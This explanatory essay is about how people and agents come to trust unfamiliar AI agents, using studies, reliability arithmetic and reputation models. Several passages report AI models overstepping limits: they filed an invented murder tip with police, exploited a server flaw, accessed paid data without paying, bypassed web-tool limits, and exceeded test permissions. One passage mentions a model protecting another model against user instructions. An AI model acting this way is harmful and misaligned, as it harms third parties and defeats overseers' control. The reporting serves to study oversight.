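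The model describes what produces trust, but some of its components have little bearing on whether the robot deserves it. Danger and a deadline give the firefighter a reason to act quickly, but they are not evidence that the robot can find a survivor. Surface cues can mislead. Webb and Hunt give the example of a user who imagines a robot as a loyal friend, like a trained dog, when it runs a simple loop of observing and acting. A software agent has no body, so its surface cues are its name, tone and fluent writing, all of which the developer can choose. Early trust in such an agent therefore has to rest mainly on imported information.

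People will probably need to rely on swift trust often. In *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams*, Milivojevic, Sobhani and colleagues (2024) expect people to meet so many kinds of robot that they will have little chance to get to know any one of them. The researchers treat swift trust in a robot as provisional, and compare it to two parties having no prior agreement but assuming their goals match well enough for the task. Members of a film crew can usually assume this because they all want to finish the scene, but the owner of the firm has less reason to assume it about the agent.

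### A job title without a profession

On a film set, people can tell from someone's role which jobs that person should do and roughly how well they can do them. Knowing who should do a job carries over easily to AI agents. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (Pranav V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a software project in which agents act as chief executive, chief technology officer, programmer, reviewer and tester, so everyone can see which agent writes the code and which one tests it. Such role clarity was one of the two best predictors of trust in the survey of project managers.

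The second part doesn't carry over so well. A gaffer earns the title through years of work under people who control hiring, whereas a user can make any agent a tester with one line of instructions. Pranav V and colleagues note that the same agents could fill other roles in their example, and suggest assigning roles according to what each agent does reliably. A title may still help by steering an AI model towards the relevant part of the professional writing it learned from. But nobody in the profession has examined the resulting agent, and two agents called "tester" may have nothing else in common.

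Professional training also teaches people where their authority ends. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, was making up and carrying out sample tasks on randomly selected web pages. It submitted an invented sighting through a police tip form about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. The instructions did not forbid submitting forms, but few human testers would need a written rule to know that they shouldn't invent evidence in a murder case.

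The false tip is one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude models also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, accessed data without the required token or fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on their web tool. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) describes, among other examples, a query to a state agency's database without paying the fee.

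Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal, but the cases matter for early trust because several of these agents worked around a restriction instead of stopping. A new grip who finds the equipment van locked will normally ask for the key, and that expectation is partly why it is safe to send a stranger to the van. If the firm's agent cannot open a supplier's account, the owner needs to know whether it will ask for help or look for another way in.

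### Which record counts?

An AI agent's track record can be far larger than a human worker's, because every copy of a model adds to it and the developer can run the model on the same task thousands of times. But it is harder to know which part of that record applies to the job at hand.

Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts of model activity for *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It found the four cases it already knew about in which models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and no others as severe. That is about one in 120 million. But only 9.2 million transcripts passed the first stage of the search, which looked for signs of internet access, and a model with no internet connection can hardly break into someone else's server. Among those 9.2 million, the rate is about one in 2.3 million.

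The other figure comes from a security test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which had deliberately enabled internet access and switched off the usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond what the testers had allowed in 9 of 43 runs, or about one in five. The two figures cover different models, conditions and kinds of misconduct, so neither can be used to correct the other. The firm's owner needs a third figure, for invoices. Even a developer's frank account of its failures may not help. As Rijo points out, Anthropic's report on unintended actions doesn't give the number of incidents or transcripts reviewed, or the share of runs affected.

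A record of correct answers can also hide inconsistency. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Each of the five succeeded at least once in every family, so they usually had the ability but sometimes failed to use it.

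Part of that gap is arithmetic. An agent that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four tasks in a row right about 89% of the time, but 30 invoices in a row only about 40% of the time. The exam's exact figures probably don't apply to invoices. Kelly and colleagues chose starting questions that at least one model had got wrong, which makes models look less reliable than they are on ordinary easy tasks. But each question needed only one answer, and an agent that opens files, compares accounts and makes payments has more chances to go wrong.

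The record may also stop applying when the agent changes. Pranav V and colleagues argue that trust in a software agent may depend on its model, its tools and its prompts (the instructions it receives), and any of these can change while the name stays the same. Jøsang and Ismail's method can account for this by giving old reports less weight. Suppose an agent has earned the first gaffer's belief, Beta(19, 1), and the developer then replaces its model. If the owner thinks the old record deserves a tenth of its previous weight, the belief becomes Beta(1.9, 0.1), the same as the second gaffer's. An update can therefore make trust fragile even if no one has seen the agent do worse.

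How people rely on the agent also matters. Pranav V and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a small correction to a program. If a developer reads the correction before accepting it, the main questions are whether it works and whether it fits the surrounding code. If the agent installs it without review, it becomes more important to know how much harm a mistake could do, whether anyone would notice, and whether the agent will behave the same way next time. Hundreds of good corrections under review are therefore only partial evidence that it is safe to stop reviewing. The paper is conceptual and contains no data, but the example fits the earlier model, in which a stranger doesn't have to be as reliable when checking is easy.

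### Who loses the next job?

A careless grip risks losing future work, but the agent that invented the murder tip had nothing comparable at stake, because its run ended long before anyone complained. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the authorities criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident. The company then switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new monitoring worked.

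The prospect of future dealings mainly influences the developer, and it affects a running agent only through what the developer does in response. A developer that fears losing customers can retrain a model, narrow its access or watch it more closely. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier (a program that sorts actions into types) that looks for attempts to escape a testing environment. When it detects an attempt, it blocks the action before the action takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

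This can work well for conduct that the developer can see and that many customers care about. It works less well for the owner of one small firm, because the developer might never notice that owner's loss of a few hundred pounds. In a small labour pool, a grip could lose much of next year's work over a single complaint from a gaffer. The same complaint about an agent with millions of users would have almost no effect on its developer unless many others made it too. A large developer has a public name to protect and cannot easily abandon it, but an unknown one can close down and reappear under another name, like a dishonest seller on an auction site.

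The owner may also hear about the agent from someone who recommends it, such as an accountant. Like a gaffer hiring grips, the accountant has a stake in the choice, because a bad recommendation could lose them a client. But the recommendation is only as reliable as the accountant's knowledge of the agent. If the accountant last tested it two updates ago, it may now behave differently.

### When copies fail together

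Copies of a model have even more in common than two grips who learned the same bad knot from one teacher, because the copies share all of their training.

Suppose three clerks who trained separately check the same invoice, and each misses one forgery in ten. If their errors are independent, all three will miss a forgery with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one time in 1,000. Now suppose three copies of one model check the invoice instead, and each also misses one forgery in ten. If the copies always give the same answer on a share *s* of forgeries and their errors are independent on the rest, the probability that all three miss a forgery is 0.1*s* + 0.001(1 − *s*).

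| Share of forgeries on which the copies answer alike | Chance that all three overlook a forgery |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| One in ten | 1.1% |
| Half | 5.1% |
| All | 10% |

If the copies answer alike on only one forgery in ten, they let through about 11 times as many forgeries as the clerks do. More copies won't solve the problem. If they answer alike on half of all forgeries, even a thousand copies would all miss 5% of forgeries, whereas with a fourth independent clerk, the clerks would all miss only one in 10,000.

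Shared errors also change how losses are spread. If a new kind of forged invoice is sent to 100 firms, each with a 1% chance of paying it, the expected number of payments is one, whether clerks or AI agents handle the invoices. With 100 independent clerks, the chance that ten or more firms pay is well under one in a million. With 100 copies of one AI agent that always respond alike, there is a 99% chance that no firm pays and a 1% chance that they all do. A forger with access to a copy can also raise the 1% chance by testing forgeries on it until one works.

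Real copies are less uniform than this. In the British security test, most runs of Mythos 5 stayed within the permitted limits, so copies can share a tendency without all acting on it. The test didn't measure how well one copy would catch another's mistakes, because no copy was checking the others. Sameness also has advantages, since a test of one copy is evidence about all of them, and a developer can correct a fault in every copy at once, which a film union can't do for its members.

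Using a different model for the second check should help, but different models can still share a source of error. All four unauthorised-access incidents that Anthropic described happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Human strangers fail more independently than copies of a model do, but they can also share a source of error. On the night of the Manchester bombing, any fire officer who asked the fire control room about Operation Plato would have got the same wrong answer.

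Calibrating trust makes no difference if a person and an automated system perform very similarly across cases, according to research cited in the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by a US expert committee. By the same logic, an owner gains nothing by choosing which of two copies of an AI agent to believe if both are wrong about the same invoices.

### Can anyone trust a machine?

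Many philosophers would say that the owner can rely on the agent but cannot trust it, because trusting someone means counting on their goodwill and a machine has none. An actor may be annoyed when an alarm clock fails, but will feel let down when a friend who promised to call doesn't bother. An actor under a heavy lamp also counts on the grips to care that somebody is standing there. An agent may write that it will take great care with the firm's accounts, but its developer could have trained it to write that about anyone's accounts.

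This is a strong objection to describing an agent as benevolent, but as a general account of trust it doesn't explain trust on film sets well. The actor knows very little about the grips' goodwill and, if Kramer is right, mostly trusts the system that trained them. If trust required knowledge of a particular person's goodwill, much of the swift trust between humans would also be mere reliance. A defender of the view can answer that people presume ordinary decency in any stranger and would resent its absence. That seems right, but strangers and agents still differ, because nobody yet knows what is safe to presume about an unfamiliar agent.

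Others reply that people and organisations already respond to agents as if they had intentions. The National Academies committee notes that people respond socially to technology much as they do to each other, but that trust in technology may differ from trust in people. Developers also use such language, as when Anthropic describes on its Alignment Science Blog cases in which a model "pursues its own motivation against a user's instructions", for example by protecting another model.

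This reply proves little by itself, since people also talk to ordinary machines as if they had intentions. Talking about intentions is more useful with an agent, though, because an agent that fails to reach its goal one way may try another. Someone who asks what the agent is trying to achieve is more likely to foresee a workaround than someone who asks only how often it breaks down. But a party can have intentions without goodwill, as a swindler does. The reply is therefore a reasonable argument for asking about an agent's integrity, meaning whether it keeps to limits, but a weak one for crediting it with benevolence. Webb and Hunt adopt a similar model of trust in robots, which consists of capability, predictability and integrity, with no separate component for benevolence.

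Much practical advice is the same whether or not an AI agent can have goodwill. The owner should still compare the gain from a correct payment with the cost of a wrong one, cap what the agent can spend and check its work where checking is easy. The question matters more for predicting how the agent will respond to being trusted or checked. Some people work less willingly when they feel distrusted, and in Campagna's experiment, negotiators who showed more trust met with more trustworthy behaviour. If an agent has neither resentment nor goodwill, the only drawback of checking is the time it takes, and giving the agent more freedom won't make it more careful. An agent trained on human writing might still imitate either reaction. A developer could test for this by giving an agent the same tasks with and without notice of an inspection, and would not need to settle whether the agent has goodwill.

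Goodwill also matters for repairing trust. When a film grip apologises for a loose cable, the apology is some evidence that the grip cares and will check the next one. If an agent has no goodwill, its apology gives little reason to expect better work unless something else has changed, such as its instructions, its access or the model itself. The owner of such an agent should wait for one of these changes, or for new test results, before relying on it again.

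The dispute does not decide whether an agent should make moral choices. Webb and Hunt discuss a robot that is watching a building when a civilian needs help to get away. They say it should ideally pass the decision to a human teammate, because interpreting values in such situations is a human responsibility. Anyone who thinks robots lack goodwill will agree with that conclusion, but Webb and Hunt's reason for it would hold even if the robot meant well. Similarly, a developer cannot escape blame by pointing to an agent's intentions, just as an employer often has to answer for what an employee does at work.

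The dispute also affects how researchers should interpret their results. According to the National Academies committee, many studies of system performance measure trust by whether people rely on a machine or comply with it. These studies don't measure trust if trust requires goodwill, and even if it doesn't, they don't distinguish employees who trust an agent from those who have to use it.

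## How do people judge an unfamiliar AI agent, and what helps them?

To test whether people's trust in an AI system is calibrated, researchers have to know how reliable the system is. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) scripted a simulated assistant's answers, so they knew how often it was right. Their 240 American participants used the same assistant for three tasks. It was right 30% of the time when judging whether sentences were grammatical, 60% when planning a day's travel and 90% when answering questions about pictures.

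Participants did the tasks in random order, with ten rounds of each. In every round they chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

### What people expect at first

People's first estimates of the assistant's accuracy depended partly on their general attitude to machines. Each extra point on a five-point scale of readiness to trust automation went with an estimate 8.43 percentage points higher. This fell to 7.29 points when the model also included AI literacy and how much people enjoy demanding thought. Each extra point on the AI literacy scale was associated with an increase of 2.27 points. Participants gave each estimate before any feedback on that task, but by the second and third tasks they had already seen the assistant do something else.

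These differences are in how much people trusted the assistant, not in how well they judged it. Everyone had the same assistant, so optimists had no better information than sceptics. Higher estimates were more likely to be right about the pictures and wrong about the grammar. People who knew more about AI were more hopeful on average, but this doesn't show that they knew where the assistant would fail.

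People's confidence in the AI also carried over between tasks. Someone who finished one task 10 points more confident in the AI began the next about 3 points more confident. With that earlier confidence held constant, people's expectations for the three tasks differed by less than 3 points, although the AI's actual accuracy differed by up to 60 points.

Some of this carry-over probably reflects a stable difference between hopeful and doubtful people. When Biswas and colleagues compared each participant only with themselves, the link nearly vanished, but that test is weak because each person changed tasks only twice. The random order of the tasks allows a better test. After a task on which the AI had been 10 points more accurate, people expected about 0.9 points more from it on the next. People who had just done the pictures instead of the grammar therefore expected about 5 points more, a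 real but small effect.

Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over between tasks as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict. If the same model does both tasks, success at the first is some reason to expect success at the second, and the mistake is to give it too much weight.

Within a task, people adjusted their estimates in the right direction, but too slowly. The researchers asked participants what they would believe if the next answer were right and if it were wrong. They used these replies to work out how much weight each person's first estimate carried, with the same Beta distribution as in the example of the two gaffers. They then calculated how far each real answer should have moved the estimate, and found that people's estimates moved about half that far. The gaffer with little evidence, whose estimate should fall from 0.95 to 0.633 after one mistake, would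 stop at about 0.79. Noise in participants' replies to the hypothetical questions could explain some of this shortfall, so people may adjust more than the figure suggests.

Participants acted on these estimates. Expecting 40 points more accuracy from the AI roughly doubled the odds of handing over the next question, while being 40 points more confident in oneself nearly halved them. Overestimating the AI could therefore lead to more wrong answers. The grammar questions had only two possible answers, and a participant who handed one over would usually have done better by guessing at random.

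### An AI teammate that was really a person

In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (Qin, Lee and Sajda, 2025), three players steered a spacecraft through a series of rings in virtual reality. One controlled left and right, one up and down, and one the speed, and each saw only part of the view. Ten teams had three people, and twelve had two people and "Alice", whom the researchers introduced as an advanced AI agent. Alice was actually an experimenter who was an expert at the task and used a voice changer.

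After the first session, players rated Alice less helpful and a weaker leader than all-human teams rated the person with the same job. By the third session, the ratings were about equal, and trust in Alice had risen significantly.

Trust in Alice rose without any sign that the teams were working better. Teams with Alice passed through fewer rings overall than teams with a human counterpart, and the difference was significant in the second and third sessions but not in the first. Players also pressed their controls more often with Alice and talked less. Alice was an expert and the human counterparts were beginners, so people may have underrated Alice at first and then corrected the mistake. But without a separate measure of how well Alice flew, nobody can tell whether the later ratings were more accurate than the early ones.

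The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of believing that a teammate is an AI, either. Alice was always the same expert, working at an ordinary monitor, while the other players were novices in headsets. A better test would put the same expert in every team and tell only half of them that the expert was an AI. Even then, the results would show how people treat a human they believe to be an AI, which may differ from how they treat a real agent that makes different kinds of mistakes.

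### Does a humanlike manner win trust?

A developer can give an agent a friendly name and manner in an afternoon. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this makes people trust it more. In the study, 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States each chatted for a few minutes with one of four versions of a chatbot about everyday subjects such as food. The most humanlike version had a human name and picture, wrote informally at varying speed, and showed warmth and interest in the user. The least humanlike had a robot picture and kept to the facts.

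Participants then played a trust game once. Each started with 100 points, worth real money, and could send any number to the chatbot. The researchers tripled the points sent, and the chatbot decided how many to return. Participants gained from sending points only if the chatbot returned more than a third of the tripled amount. They knew that it aimed to maximise its own points, which gave it a reason to return nothing in a game played once.

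People rated the most humanlike version of the chatbot about 0.4 points more human than the least humanlike one on a five-point scale, and they sent it more messages. But they entrusted both versions with almost exactly the same amount of money, and the sample was large enough to rule out all but small effects. Ratings of the chatbot's competence and intelligence didn't change either.

People were right to ignore the chatbot's name and warm tone, because these did not predict how it would divide the points. That is fairly good news about calibration, but whether people sent a sensible amount depends on how much the chatbot gave back.

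Results may also differ between countries in ways the average doesn't show. In Brazil, humanlike design was associated with higher self-reported trust, while in Japan one humanlike version lowered it. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues present these results as exploratory because each version had only about 100 users per country. They also warn that a humanlike manner might matter more when people want medical or financial advice than when they talk about dinner.

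Their earlier study of 1,100 people in ten countries gives a reason to be careful with ratings in general. When asked about consciousness on a scale, 75% of people rated the chatbot as conscious, but fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness when asked an open question about what had made it seem human or not. Most talked about practical things, such as how well the conversation flowed and how fast the replies came. A question about trust could also lead people to judge something they wouldn't have brought up themselves.

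### Reading about an agent or practising with it

People can also prepare before they rely on an agent. Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025), in *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, compared two ways to prepare, using a computer game about aerial surveillance. Each of 60 players flew one aircraft while a simple rule-based agent flew another. In each four-minute round, they had to find out which targets were hostile and what weapons they had. Identifying a target was safe, but identifying a weapon meant flying within its range. The agent's aircraft could survive more damage than the player's, so it made sense to send the agent to identify the weapons.

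Before the four scored rounds, 20 players read a six-page document about how the agent made decisions and what it did well and badly. The document resembled the model cards that developers publish about their AI models. Another 20 played a practice round with the agent. The rest learned only how to give it commands.

Both prepared groups sent the agent to the weapons more often than the unprepared group did, especially in the first two rounds. The unprepared players gradually discovered the same strategy. Those who had read the document adopted it fastest, but many left all the dangerous work to the agent. This usually earned about 1,300 points: 600 for identifying the targets and 700 for bringing their own aircraft home undamaged. A team that identified everything early could also earn a bonus, which reached 1,260 points in one case. But the agent couldn't get to all the weapons in time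 by itself, so players had to take some risk to win the bonus.

The document probably had this effect because it gave readers a safe plan before they had tried anything else. Practising with the agent encouraged players to experiment, and they made more use of its automatic mode, in which it chose its own priorities. Six players in the other groups said they hesitated to use that mode because they didn't understand it and didn't want to try it when points were at stake.

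The readers scored 1,287 on average, nearly the same as those who had practised (1,295) and the unprepared (1,275). Caution kept many readers from the highest scores, but many of the players who chased the bonus lost more through damage than they gained. Whether the readers were too cautious depends on the user's priorities. Someone about to give an agent a bank card might gladly give up some possible gain to lower the risk of a loss.

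Preparation improved calibration in one practical sense, because players gave the agent more of the work that suited it, but it is less clear that they understood the agent better. When asked to predict what it would do in three situations, the prepared groups averaged about 1.85 correct answers and the unprepared group 1.50, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Practice seemed to teach people how the agent moved, but not how it chose its targets.

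In interviews, players said it helped most to know how the agent made decisions and what its strengths and weaknesses were. Most found its exact formulas too complicated to use. More control wasn't always better. Seven players steered the agent so closely that they neglected their own aircraft. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining documents, structured practice and free exploration. That seems sensible, but they tested documents and practice only separately.

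### Live trust indicators

A document can describe an agent's usual weaknesses, but users can't tell from it whether a particular answer is bad. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot interface meant to help with this. It displays estimates of how trustworthy the system is and how much the user trusts it, along with the gap between them. Fifteen people used it for hiring, financial or legal tasks, in 144 recorded steps. A hidden researcher sometimes introduced faults or prompted the chatbot to correct or explain an answer.

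When the user's trust seemed too high, the screen warned that the system could make mistakes. In the 26 steps where this warning was the only intervention, the estimate of the user's trust stayed the same 21 times. It also stayed the same after 16 of 25 faults. The interface's rules called for some action in 103 of the 144 steps, and people may soon stop reading a warning that is nearly always there.

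The study also shows that an intervention can raise trust while making calibration worse. In four steps where users already seemed to trust the chatbot too much, it added an explanation without changing its answer. Trust rose in three of them, and the gap narrowed in only one. Corrections narrowed the gap in all six cases of excessive trust, but largely because the interface automatically raised the chatbot's score whenever it recorded a correction. Because the chatbot itself had become more trustworthy, the gap could narrow without users becoming better at judging it. A user who needs a correct contract may still benefit more from a corrected answer than from knowing when to doubt the chatbot.

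The indicator was badly calibrated at first. It gave the chatbot an initial score of 0.925, taken from a broad multiple-choice exam for AI models, while the participants' initial trust, measured by a questionnaire, averaged 0.658. The interface therefore classed all 15 participants as too suspicious before they had seen any answers, and its message for suspicious users was that they could rely on the system. A lawyer would have been right to doubt that an exam score was much evidence of how well the chatbot would handle a particular employment dispute.

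Ding and colleagues don't claim to have shown what causes trust to change, because their study had so few participants and a researcher decided when to step in. Their results are more useful as a list of things that can go wrong with an indicator. The first is that users have to trust the indicator too, usually with even less evidence than they have about the agent.

### When the robots stop answering

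*Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* describes an experiment in which each participant worked with two mobile robots on a search like one a firefighter might make. According to King's College London's *Ad hoc mobile human-robot teams for inspection*, the participants had never used the robots before and would not use them again. The experimenters deliberately interrupted communications so that the robots stopped responding, and later restored contact.

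Webb and Hunt describe how 22 people reacted to such an interruption in a test area of about 200 square metres. The robots searched around the edge until the person called one over to help. After the interruption, one participant said that a real gas leak would have been fatal, and added, "Once you've broken the trust, there is no trust." Participants tended to see a robot that stayed close as part of the team, but a robot that stood nearby without responding especially frustrated them.

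These people seem to have reacted much more strongly than those who watched an assistant get grammar questions wrong. The stakes may explain some of the difference, since the grammar assistant's mistakes cost participants at most part of a small bonus. Silence is also harder to overlook than a slightly wrong answer, and people tend to express themselves more strongly in an interview than on a rating slider. The robot study was exploratory, so these are guesses.

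It is reasonable to lose some trust in a robot that stops responding, because a silent robot can't help in a fire. Losing all trust may be an overreaction if the fault was in a radio link that now works. The participants couldn't tell what had caused the silence, much like the members of email teams who had to guess why a colleague had gone quiet. A refusal can cause the same problem. Webb, Huang and colleagues note in *When Robots Say No* that a user in another part of the building may doubt a robot's integrity if it declines a request. If the robot reports a blocked staircase, the user can check that report and plan around the blockage.

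Changes in a participant's trust also correlated with how closely their movements matched those of the robot they used most. Webb and Hunt suggest that a robot could use such signals to detect falling trust before anything obvious has gone wrong. But movement could at best show how much someone trusts the robot, and wouldn't show whether that trust is justified.

### Enough trust for the task

Much research on trust in robots looks for ways to repair trust after a mistake, but according to Webb and Hunt, no method of repair has proved better than the rest. They propose aiming instead for sufficient trust for the task at hand. A robot can try to raise people's trust when it is too low for the job, and a timely warning can lower their trust when it exceeds what the robot's abilities justify. People can also take more control so that the job requires less trust. In Webb and Hunt's examples,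 a slow rover might map an empty building alone, while an unreliable drone near civilians should give up some of its autonomy to a person.

Taking more control is the most useful of these options with a newcomer, because it works even when nobody knows how reliable the newcomer is. It reduces the harm from a failure, so relying on the robot can become worthwhile even if nobody's opinion of the robot changes.

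Sufficient trust can still be badly calibrated. A commander whose mission depends on a robot has a motive to raise the crew's trust to the required level, whether or not the robot's performance justifies it. The option of lowering trust guards against this only if somebody knows the robot's limits. *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments* (Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues, 2025) has a similar problem. It proposes adapting an AI's explanations to signs of stress in the user, and it lists reassuring explanations, along with corrective ones, as a way to recover trust when the AI is performing badly, though a well-calibrated user would then trust the AI less.

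Webb and Hunt want teams to agree in advance when a robot should hand over control. They recognise that people who have just met the robot will have little time to do this, so they suggest standard rules for each field, such as the emergency services. A firefighter could then expect an unfamiliar robot to hand over control in familiar circumstances. Webb and Hunt have not tested their proposal as a whole.

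### A first hour with a personal agent

Suppose a teacher has just given a personal agent access to their email and a payment method, and wants it to arrange a weekend away with three friends. Nobody has tested a routine for the first hour with a new agent, but the research suggests one.

| Minutes | What the teacher does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | States the agent's role and limits, and reads about its weaknesses | Partly tested: reading helped players in the game that Bowers and colleagues used. Stating a role is inferred from research on human teams |
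| 10–25 | Gives it small tasks that are easy to undo | Partly tested: a practice round helped in the same game. The choice of tasks is inferred |
| 25–50 | Checks its work wherever a mistake would be costly | Inferred from the model of reliance, not tested |
| 50–60 | Widens its permissions for one kind of task at a time | Inferred, not tested |

The teacher first writes down the job, which is to find trains and a hotel for four people for at most £400 and draft the messages to the friends. The agent must ask before it sends or buys anything. If a website blocks it, it must stop and tell the teacher, because Claude models in Anthropic's tests sometimes worked around restrictions. Written limits may not be enough, so where the software allows it, the teacher lets the agent draft messages but not send them, and gives it a prepaid card with a small balance.

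The teacher starts with tasks whose answers they already know. The agent finds last year's hotel booking, summarises a conversation the teacher has read and drafts a reply to a friend. The teacher also asks for train times without giving a date, to see whether the agent asks for one or guesses. Since good work on one task tends to raise expectations of the next, the teacher keeps separate tallies for finding information, writing messages and making bookings. The value of separate tallies is another inference, as no experiment has shown that they improve calibration.

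How much to check depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If a correct booking saves the teacher effort worth £10 and a wrong one loses £190, relying on the agent without checking makes sense only if it is right more than 95% of the time. If the hotel offers free cancellation and a mistake costs only £10 to fix, the threshold falls to 50%. The teacher therefore asks for a room with free cancellation, but still checks the dates, price and terms before the agent pays. An email can't be cancelled once it has arrived, so the teacher reads every message addressed to someone outside the group before the agent sends it.

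By the end of the hour, the agent might have drafted ten good messages to the friends and made two correct bookings. If the teacher started with no information, Beta(1, 1), the estimated chance that the next one is good is about 92% for messages and 75% for bookings. That may be enough to let the agent send routine messages to the three friends, who will forgive a clumsy sentence. Two correct bookings are far too few to justify unchecked bookings that could lose £190. Those would need 18 successes in a row just to break even, and an hour is too short for that, however well it goes. The estimates may also be too high, because the tasks were easy and the teacher was watching.

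The teacher's response to a mistake should depend on the kind of mistake. If the agent books the wrong date, the teacher has reason to check its bookings more carefully, but little reason to stop it from writing to friends. If it finds a way to send a message that the teacher had told it only to draft, the teacher should withdraw its permission to send or buy anything, even if the message was perfect.

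## How can an agent judge a newcomer that has no record?

The teacher could spend an hour trying out a personal agent, but a buyer's agent may have to choose a supplier within minutes. Suppose it has offers from three unknown supplier agents called Ash, Birch and Cedar. A correct delivery is worth £100 to the buyer and a failed one costs £400, so relying on a supplier without checks makes sense only if the chance of a correct delivery is above 0.8.

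Ash and Birch are new to this buyer but have worked for others, so a record exists somewhere. Cedar started trading this morning and has no record. Researchers on multi-agent systems, in which many software agents deal with each other, studied both cases long before today's AI agents existed.

### Witnesses and references

*An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems* (Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, 2006) presents FIRE, a method for systems in which agents with different owners come and go and no central authority controls them. After every deal, each agent rates its partner from −1 to +1 on something such as quality or honesty.

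To judge Ash, the buyer's agent can look for witnesses, meaning agents that have dealt with Ash. It asks two agents it knows. An agent that has dealt with Ash sends back its ratings, and one that hasn't suggests two others that are more likely to know. The search stops when the buyer's agent has enough ratings or the chain of referrals is five links long.

A new customer doesn't have to search for references, because Birch supplies them. After each deal, Birch asks the customer for a signed rating, keeps the best ones and shows them to any new customer that asks. The digital signature lets the new customer check who wrote a reference and that Birch hasn't altered it, but not whether the reference is honest.

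Both methods turn a set of ratings into an expected rating and a measure of its reliability. The expected rating is a weighted average, and each rating's weight halves every five rounds of trading. If the weights add up to *w*, the reliability is 1 − 0.5^*w*, but it is lower if the ratings disagree. Three new witness ratings of 0.2 therefore have a reliability of 0.875, and two new references of 0.8 have a reliability of 0.75. FIRE counts references half as much as witnesses because suppliers choose their own references. The combined rating is (0.875 × 0.2 + 0.375 × 0.8)/1.25, or 0.38.

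Huynh and colleagues tested FIRE in a simulated market with 100 suppliers: 45 bad, 40 ordinary, 10 good and 5 erratic. Groups of 500 buyers chose suppliers by different methods, and each deal was worth between −10 and 10 to the buyer. Buyers that used their own experience and witnesses gained an average of 0.40 from their fifth deal and 2.57 from their tenth. Buyers that also used references gained 5.02 and 5.89. Buyers that used only their own experience needed more than 100 deals to do reasonably well, and even then gained less than buyers with references did from their fifth.

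These are large gains, but Huynh and colleagues assumed that every witness and referee told the truth, which they admit is unrealistic. Selective references were also fairly harmless in their market, because a bad supplier whose deals were worth −5 on average would almost never have one worth more than 0, so even its best references would show that it was bad.

References that give only "satisfied" or "not satisfied" are much easier to exploit. Suppose Birch has done 20 jobs and shows five good references. A supplier that succeeds 90% of the time can practically always find five satisfied customers among 20, but one that succeeds only 30% of the time still has about a 76% chance of finding them. If the buyer's agent asks about the *last* five jobs, the chance of a perfect set is 59% for the good supplier and 0.24% for the bad one. This works only if someone other than Birch keeps count of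 the jobs, so that Birch can't leave one out.

Lying witnesses are harder to deal with. *Trust and Reputation in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Huynh, 2006) adds a model of how credible each witness and referee is. An earlier system, TRAVOS, compares a witness's report with what the buyer's agent then experiences, and gives less weight to witnesses whose reports don't match. But an agent that is new to the market has no experience to compare with the reports. A witness can also send many accurate reports about small deals before lying about a large one.

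Neither method works for Cedar, which has no past customers. Huynh and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a new supplier join a scheme that vouches for its members, much as a car dealer becomes an authorised dealer. FIRE can take membership into account through rules that the agent's owner writes. Their examples include expecting slightly lower quality than agreed from an ordinary seller and the agreed quality from a government seller. They didn't test such rules, because the right ones depend on the market.

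### Learning from similar agents

An agent can also learn such rules from its own experience. Burnett, Norman and Sycara (2013), in *Stereotypical Trust and Bias in Dynamic Multiagent Systems*, call the learned rules stereotypes. The agent records each past partner's visible features and how it behaved. A statistical model estimates which features go with good conduct, then uses the newcomer's features to produce a first estimate of how it will behave. In the Beta method, this estimate replaces the usual starting value of 0.5 and changes as the newcomer works.

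Suppose the buyer's agent has dealt with 40 suppliers that belong to a trade scheme and 40 that don't. Members delivered correctly 90% of the time and the others 60%. Cedar is a member, so the agent's first estimate of the chance that Cedar will deliver correctly is 90%. If half of all newcomers are members, an agent that picks newcomers at random will get a correct delivery 75% of the time, while one that picks only members will get one 90% of the time. Checking membership would not help if members and non-members were equally reliable.

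According to Burnett and colleagues, stereotypes can make an agent more confident in its judgements when it has little experience or reputation to go on. Agents can also share their stereotypes and use them to detect bias in the opinions they receive. But this confidence is only useful if the features that the stereotypes rely on predict conduct, and whether they do will vary from market to market.

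If the scheme's members differ widely, one failed delivery should sharply lower Cedar's estimate, as one mistake did for the second gaffer.

### Stereotypes, roles and unfairness

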